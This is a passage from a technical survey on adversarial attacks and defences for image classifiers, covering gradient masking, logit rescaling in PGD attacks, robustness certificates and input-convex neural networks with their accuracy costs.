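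Ozbulak and colleagues also state that the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero wherever the target's probability is at least 0.9. The weights still add up to 0.1 at 0.9, however, and vanish only as the probability approaches 1. The practical effect does appear in their experiments, where attacks using cross-entropy could not raise the target logit beyond a certain level, while attacks on the logits could. This limits the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, but it doesn't stop the attack from finding one.

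In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep cross-entropy for untargeted attacks but rescale the logits before each step. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiply by a number $t$, chosen to keep the main part of the gradient as large as possible relative to rounding error. With two classes, this amounts to maximizing $t/(1+e^t)$, which gives $t\approx1.28$. The two scaled logits then differ by about 1.28, however confident the original prediction was.

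They ran PGD for 100 steps with each score and compared the results with published ones from an ensemble of attacks that used at least 4,900 steps. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the defences.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaled | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Uncovering limits, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 67.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
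| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 86.82% | 86.59% | 82.93% |

In the first row, the cross-entropy attack overstated accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, and rescaling removed nearly all the error. Attacking a difference of logits worked equally well, giving 40.07%, so the cross-entropy attack had failed because it lacked a gradient of usable size.

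The two-point drop in the second row is harder to attribute to rounding because, with more than two classes, rescaling also changes the weight each wrong class receives, which changes the gradient's direction even in exact arithmetic. In the last two rows, rescaling barely helped, but the ensemble found many more adversarial examples. Poor local optima are therefore a more likely cause there than rounding, although the ensemble also had far more steps and included attacks that don't use gradients.

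### When a failed attack looks like robustness

Gradient masking means that a classifier's gradients are little use to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The defence itself often causes this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine uncertified defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were said to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attack, and attacks designed to work around those gradients could get past such defences.

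The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways defences can make gradients unreliable. Some defences include an operation with no derivative or with unstable arithmetic, so the computed gradient is missing or wrong. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes between evaluations of the same image, which undermines the assumption that it varies slowly. A third group feeds a network's output back into it many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

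Training can mask gradients without any such component. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from FGSM, the one-step attack. It classified 87.4% of unaltered images correctly and 90.9% of images altered by FGSM, but 0.0% of those altered by seven steps of PGD. The gradient at the original image had become a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget, so the assumption that the gradient varies slowly failed. PGD exposed the weakness simply by recomputing the gradient at each step.

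Logit pairing led to a similar mistake because PGD got stuck in poor local optima. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to produce similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, up from 1.5% for the previous best defence. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that these networks were not drastically more robust than ones with adversarial training alone. Two related methods, which didn't train on adversarial examples, distorted the loss so much that PGD with default settings often failed. With many random restarts and better settings, PGD found the adversarial examples it had missed. The narrow range of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw is therefore not a general property of neural networks.

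A very large budget can reveal masking, as it did for the ballot classifiers. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this test to defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. All but one failed under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget, and the paper attributes the remaining defence's apparent robustness to masking. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a widely used list of five warning signs misses some cases, so a defence that shows none of them may still appear robust only because its gradients are masked.

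A certificate avoids the problem but may greatly understate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared certified distances with the shortest successful perturbations that PGD found for ten MNIST images. The certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times shorter, both on normally trained networks and on adversarially trained ones. The true distance lies between the two, but PGD alone cannot determine its exact value.

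## Can a classifier be built to satisfy the assumption, and at what cost?

Designers can make a network's score convex in the input by restricting the signs of its weights. This guarantees convexity for a logit but not for a class probability, and strong convexity requires adding a quadratic term. In a two-class network with one convex score, convexity also makes it possible to certify robustness for one of the classes with little computation. Convex versions of simple fully connected networks are at least as accurate as ordinary ones, but convex versions of good convolutional networks lose two to seven percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR images.

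### Making a score convex

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced the standard construction. Write $a_\ell$ for the outputs of hidden layer $\ell$ and $\psi$ for the activation function. The layers compute

$$a_1=\psi(W_1x+b_1),\qquad a_{\ell+1}=\psi(A_\ell a_\ell+W_{\ell+1}x+b_{\ell+1}),$$

and the score $u(x)$ is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs plus an affine function of $x$. The construction has two rules. Every weight that multiplies a hidden unit (the entries of each $A_\ell$ and the final weights) must be non-negative, and $\psi$ must be convex and non-decreasing. The weights $W_\ell$, which act directly on the input, can have any sign.

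The proof goes layer by layer. The inputs to the first layer's units are affine in $x$, so they are convex. If a unit's input $h$ is convex, then for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\psi\big(h(\lambda v+(1-\lambda)w)\big)\le\psi\big(\lambda h(v)+(1-\lambda)h(w)\big)\le\lambda\psi(h(v))+(1-\lambda)\psi(h(w)).$$

The first inequality holds because $\psi$ is non-decreasing and the second because $\psi$ is convex, so the unit's output is convex. The next layer adds such outputs with non-negative weights, which preserves convexity, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the score. A single negative weight can break convexity, since $-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ is concave.

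ReLU, softplus and max-pooling satisfy the rule for activations. Sigmoid and tanh fail it because they are not convex, and GELU fails it because it is not monotone. Convolutions are weighted sums, so they only need non-negative filters after the first layer.

The direct connections from the input to later layers partly compensate for the sign restriction. An ordinary ReLU network can copy a value forward as $s=\operatorname{ReLU}(s)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-s)$, but this needs a negative weight, which the restriction forbids.

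For ReLU versions, Amos and colleagues show that finding the lowest score is a linear program. Each hidden unit becomes a variable that must be at least zero and at least the unit's input. Since all later weights are non-negative, minimizing the score pushes each variable down to the larger of those two values, which is the ReLU output. An $L_\infty$ budget adds only linear constraints, so a linear program can also find the attack that lowers the score the most. For ordinary ReLU networks, the corresponding problem is NP-hard. Amos and colleagues consider the linear program impractical for large networks and use gradient-based methods instead.

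### From a convex score to a probability

Suppose a two-class network predicts class 1 when $u(x)>0$ and gives it the probability $p_1=\sigma(u)$. Then

$$\nabla^2p_1=p_1(1-p_1)\big[\nabla^2u+(1-2p_1)\nabla u\,\nabla u^\top\big]$$

wherever $u$ is twice differentiable. If $u$ is convex, $p_1$ is convex where it is at most one half. Above one half, a ReLU network's $p_1$ curves downwards along the gradient, as in logistic regression, because $\nabla^2u$ is zero inside each linear region.

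An attack on class 1 still benefits from the convexity of $u$. Every local minimum of $u$ within the budget is global, and $p_1$ has the same local minima because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. The attacker can also lower $u$ directly and use the $1/\sqrt T$ guarantee that Perdomo and Singer proved for linear classifiers, because their argument needs only convexity and a bounded slope. An attack on class 2 has no such guarantee, because it has to raise $u$.

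Strong convexity requires curvature in every direction, which ReLU layers don't provide. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) studies convex networks with additional quadratic terms $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert Bx+e\rVert_2^2$. Each term adds the constant matrix $\alpha B^\top B$ to the Hessian, and if the sum of these matrices has full rank, the logit is strongly convex. The simplest choice is to add $\frac\mu2\lVert x-c\rVert_2^2$ for some centre $c$. Replacing ReLU with softplus also makes the gradient Lipschitz, so the logit can be both strongly convex and smooth on the whole space.

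The probability would need far more curvature. If $u$ is a ReLU score plus this quadratic term, the formula above makes $p_1$ convex at a point with $p_1>1/2$ only if

$$\mu\ge(2p_1-1)\lVert\nabla u\rVert_2^2.$$

For $p_1=0.9$ and a gradient of length 2, $\mu$ must be at least 3.2. On the CIFAR-10 image box, a quadratic term that strong would add about 1,229 more to the logit at the corners than at the centre, which would probably outweigh the rest of the network's contribution.

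Even a convex score can have a misleading gradient at a kink. Liu and colleagues give the example $\max\{s,-2s\}$, whose minimum is at zero. Automatic differentiation, the usual way of computing gradients, may return a slope of 1 there, which wrongly implies that moving left would lower the function. On 24 strongly convex functions with minima placed at kinks, methods that used one such slope at a time never reached the required accuracy in 48 runs, while a method that computes all the valid slopes always did. An attacker usually needs less precision, because any point with $u<0$ will do. The paper's main application is battery scheduling, and its experiments minimize learned functions rather than classify images.

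### A certificate for one class

Pfrommer's feature-convex classifier protects only one class, called the sensitive class. It is designed for settings where attackers want only one kind of error. A spammer, for example, wants a filter to accept spam but has no reason to make it reject ordinary mail.

The classifier first applies a feature map $\varphi$ and then a convex function $h$, and it predicts the sensitive class when $h(\varphi(x))>0$. Let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ in the $L_p$ norm, and let $v$ be a subgradient of $h$ at $\varphi(x)$, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Where $h$ is differentiable, $v$ is its gradient. With $1/p+1/q=1$,

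$$h(\varphi(x+\delta))\ge h(\varphi(x))+\langle v,\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\rangle\ge h(\varphi(x))-\Lambda\lVert v\rVert_q\lVert\delta\rVert_p.$$

The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

$$r(x)=\frac{h(\varphi(x))}{\Lambda\lVert v\rVert_q}.$$

Without a feature map, this is the tangent distance from the earlier discussion of convex scores. Computing it does not require searching for the steepest slope nearby.

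The table uses $h(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(3x_1)+\operatorname{ReLU}(4x_2)-2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where $h=5$ and $v=(3,4)$. It also shows the case where the classifier first applies $\varphi(x)=(x,|x|)$, with absolute values taken entry by entry, and $h$ ignores the extra features. This doesn't change the function, but the certificate has to allow for $\varphi$'s Lipschitz constant, which is 2, $\sqrt2$ and 1 in the three norms.

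| Perturbation norm | $\lVert v\rVert_q$ | Certified radius | Radius with feature map | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 4 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| $L_2$ | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $L_\infty$ | 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The $L_1$ certificate falls short of the true distance because lowering $x_2$ stops helping once it reaches zero.

A feature map can also remove the attacker's convergence guarantee while the certificate remains valid. Even though $h$ is convex in the features, $h(\varphi(x))$ need not be convex in $x$. For instance, $h(a,b)=1-b$ is affine, but with $b=|x|$ it becomes the concave function $1-|x|$.

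Pfrommer tested the design on four two-class tasks and compared it with other methods that give certificates. Before the comparison, Pfrommer shifted each classifier's threshold until the classifier was about equally accurate on both classes. Otherwise, a classifier could get larger certificates by predicting the sensitive class more often.

| Task | Accuracy, feature-convex | Highest among other certified methods | Seconds per certificate | Seconds, Gaussian smoothing |
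|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 99.0% | 100% | 0.0016 | 2.2 |
| Malware images | 97.9% | 98.6% | 0.0030 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt or T-shirt | 83.1% | 87.5% | 0.0018 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, cat or dog | 68.0% | 76.1% | 0.0018 | 5.8 |

Gaussian smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority answer with high probability. It was 65.0% accurate on cats and dogs, so the convex classifier's low accuracy is not unusual for a certified method. Part of that classifier's loss of accuracy comes from penalizing its gradient during training, which enlarges its certificates. Without this penalty, it was 72.6% accurate on cats and dogs.

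The certified $L_1$ radii were similar to or larger than those of the other methods on all four tasks. The $L_2$ radii were generally slightly smaller than with Gaussian smoothing, and a network designed for $L_\infty$ certificates did much better in that norm on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks. The results differ between norms because an $L_1$ certificate divides by the largest absolute entry of the gradient, which can shrink as an image gains pixels, while an $L_\infty$ certificate divides by the sum of the absolute entries.

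This effect was largest for the malware images, in which each of the 262,144 pixels represents one byte of a program. For four common malware families, the $L_1$ radii were roughly 5,000 to 12,000, so no change to that many bytes could hide the program from the classifier. Pfrommer cautions that this has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change more bytes than that without changing what the program does. The experiment also used one malware family in place of harmless programs, which are hard to share for licensing reasons.

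### Why only one class

If $u$ is convex, the set where $u\le0$ is also convex, because if $u\le0$ at two points, then $u\le0$ everywhere on the segment between them. One class therefore occupies a convex set and the other occupies the rest of the space. The tangent plane gives a lower bound on $u$, which can guarantee robustness only for the outside class, where $u>0$.

Pfrommer illustrates this with one class clustered at the origin and the other in a ring around it. A convex score can certify the ring but not the cluster, since no convex set contains the ring and leaves out its centre. Adding $|x|$ as a feature solves this. In one dimension, for example, the function $1-|x|$ is positive on an interval around zero, and the certificate applies to points in that interval.

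Giving each class its own convex logit doesn't extend the certificate to all classes. The logits can all be convex at once, unlike non-affine class probabilities, because they don't have to sum to one. But the prediction depends on their differences, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. For example, if $z_1(x)=4|x|$ and $z_2(x)=x^2+3$, the classifier predicts class 1 on two separate intervals, where $|x|$ is between 1 and 3. At $x=2$ the margin $z_1-z_2$ is 1 and its slope is zero, so the tangent formula would certify an unlimited radius, although the label changes at a distance of 1.

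With several classes, one can make the sensitive class's logit convex and all the others concave. Every margin in favour of the sensitive class is then convex, and the smallest of the resulting radii is a valid certificate. Alternatively, a feature-convex classifier can separate the sensitive class from the rest, and an ordinary network can make the remaining decisions. Pfrommer built a version of this for the malware images, with all 24 malware families as the certified group. The combined system was 96.5% accurate.

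### Can a convex score separate cats from dogs?

A convex score can fit a two-class training set perfectly if no image of the outside class is a weighted average of images of the inside class. Pfrommer checked this for CIFAR-10's cats and dogs by trying to reconstruct each cat as a weighted average of all 5,000 dogs, and each dog from all the cats. Every attempt failed, leaving a total absolute pixel error of at least 52. So there is an input-convex ReLU network that classifies every training image correctly, whichever animal is the outside class.

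In practice, training fell far short of this. Without a feature map or data augmentation, the network reached 73.4% accuracy on the training images and 57.3% on test images with cats as the sensitive class, and 77.2% and 63.9% with dogs. Pfrommer presents reaching perfect training accuracy as an open problem. In a comparison with data augmentation, applying the feature map $(x,|x|)$ after subtracting each colour channel's average raised test accuracy from 60.2% to 72.6% for cats and from 66.4% to 72.4% for dogs.

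The existence result is weak evidence that a convex classifier would be accurate on new images. Pfrommer proves that a convex score can almost surely separate even any two classes of uniformly random points, if there are no more points than dimensions. Earlier work that the paper cites found that no CIFAR-10 test image is a weighted average of training images. So if the inside region contained only weighted averages of the training dogs, the classifier would fit the training data perfectly and label every test dog a cat. A useful convex region has to be larger, and the theorem doesn't show that there is one that classifies new images well.

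### Accuracy on standard image sets

Networks with one convex logit per class do much better. In *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020) converted ordinary architectures to convex ones by making the weights after the first layer non-negative and replacing ReLU with ELU, which lets negative values through. They also widened the first layer. The convex version of a fully connected network had higher test accuracy than the original on five of six image sets, and its accuracy was 0.03 points lower on the sixth. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. AllConv and DenseNet are convolutional networks.

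| Data | Network | Ordinary, test | Convex, test | Convex, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 63.83% | 69.89% | 73.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 92.8% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 94.06% | 91.12% | 94.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | fully connected | 32.68% | 41.08% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | AllConv | 69.5% | 65.08% | 67.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 75.36% | 68.53% | 74.9% |

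The ordinary fully connected networks overfit badly, and the sign restriction limits the overfitting. But it raised DenseNet's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.9% to 8.9%.

These figures don't show that a classifier meeting the attack theorems' assumptions can be 91% accurate, because the logits are convex but the softmax probabilities and the margins between logits generally aren't. Exactly convex logits also require non-negative scale factors in batch normalization, since a negative factor turns a convex unit into a concave one. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe a constraint that ensures this, but they found that the networks kept their desirable properties without it.

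Two other comparisons used simpler networks. *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) reports that convexity lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks only slightly, from 98.62% to 98.27% on MNIST and from 55.92% to 55.64% on CIFAR-10. Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021), in *Input Invex Neural Network*, trained a separate single-output network for each class and chose the class with the strongest response. With convolutional networks, convexity lowered accuracy from 98.08% to 94.68% on MNIST and from 87.76% to 81.27% on Fashion-MNIST.

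Sapkota and Bhattarai also tried invex functions, whose stationary points are all global minima but which need not be convex. Networks trained with a penalty encouraging this property reached 97.85% accuracy on MNIST and 87.8% on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as ordinary networks. The penalty doesn't guarantee invexity, and some of the MNIST networks violated the paper's test for it at more points than others did. A second design, which guarantees invexity by applying a convex cone to the output of an invertible network, reached 98.82% and 89.80%, though its different architecture makes a direct comparison difficult. So most of the lost accuracy seems to come from requiring convexity rather than from ruling out bad stationary points. But invexity is less useful to an attacker whose perturbations are limited in size, because a non-convex invex function can still have poor local minima on the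 boundary of the allowed perturbations.

Some of the accuracy loss may come from training difficulties. Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, examines the common method of passing a free parameter through softplus to keep a weight positive. When the parameter is below about $-2.94$, softplus has a slope below 0.05, so the gradient reaching the parameter shrinks at least twentyfold and the weight barely moves. Siahkoohi's alternative makes these weights vary with each batch of training data. On CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, this method had the highest median accuracy of the four tested and beat the rule of Sivaprasad and colleagues on four of five random seeds. These runs omitted batch normalization and data augmentation, and their accuracies were lower than in the original study.

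The gap for convolutional networks suggests that ordinary ones reach their best accuracy by using non-convex functions. It doesn't prove that they need to, because better training might close the gap, as the unfinished problem of fitting cats and dogs illustrates. Accuracy also doesn't show whether an ordinary network's score is convex. The fully connected networks were often less accurate than their convex versions, but nothing in their training made them convex. The construction also enforces convexity over the whole input space, whereas an attack theorem may need it only within a small budget around one image. An ordinary network could be convex there without any restriction on its weights.
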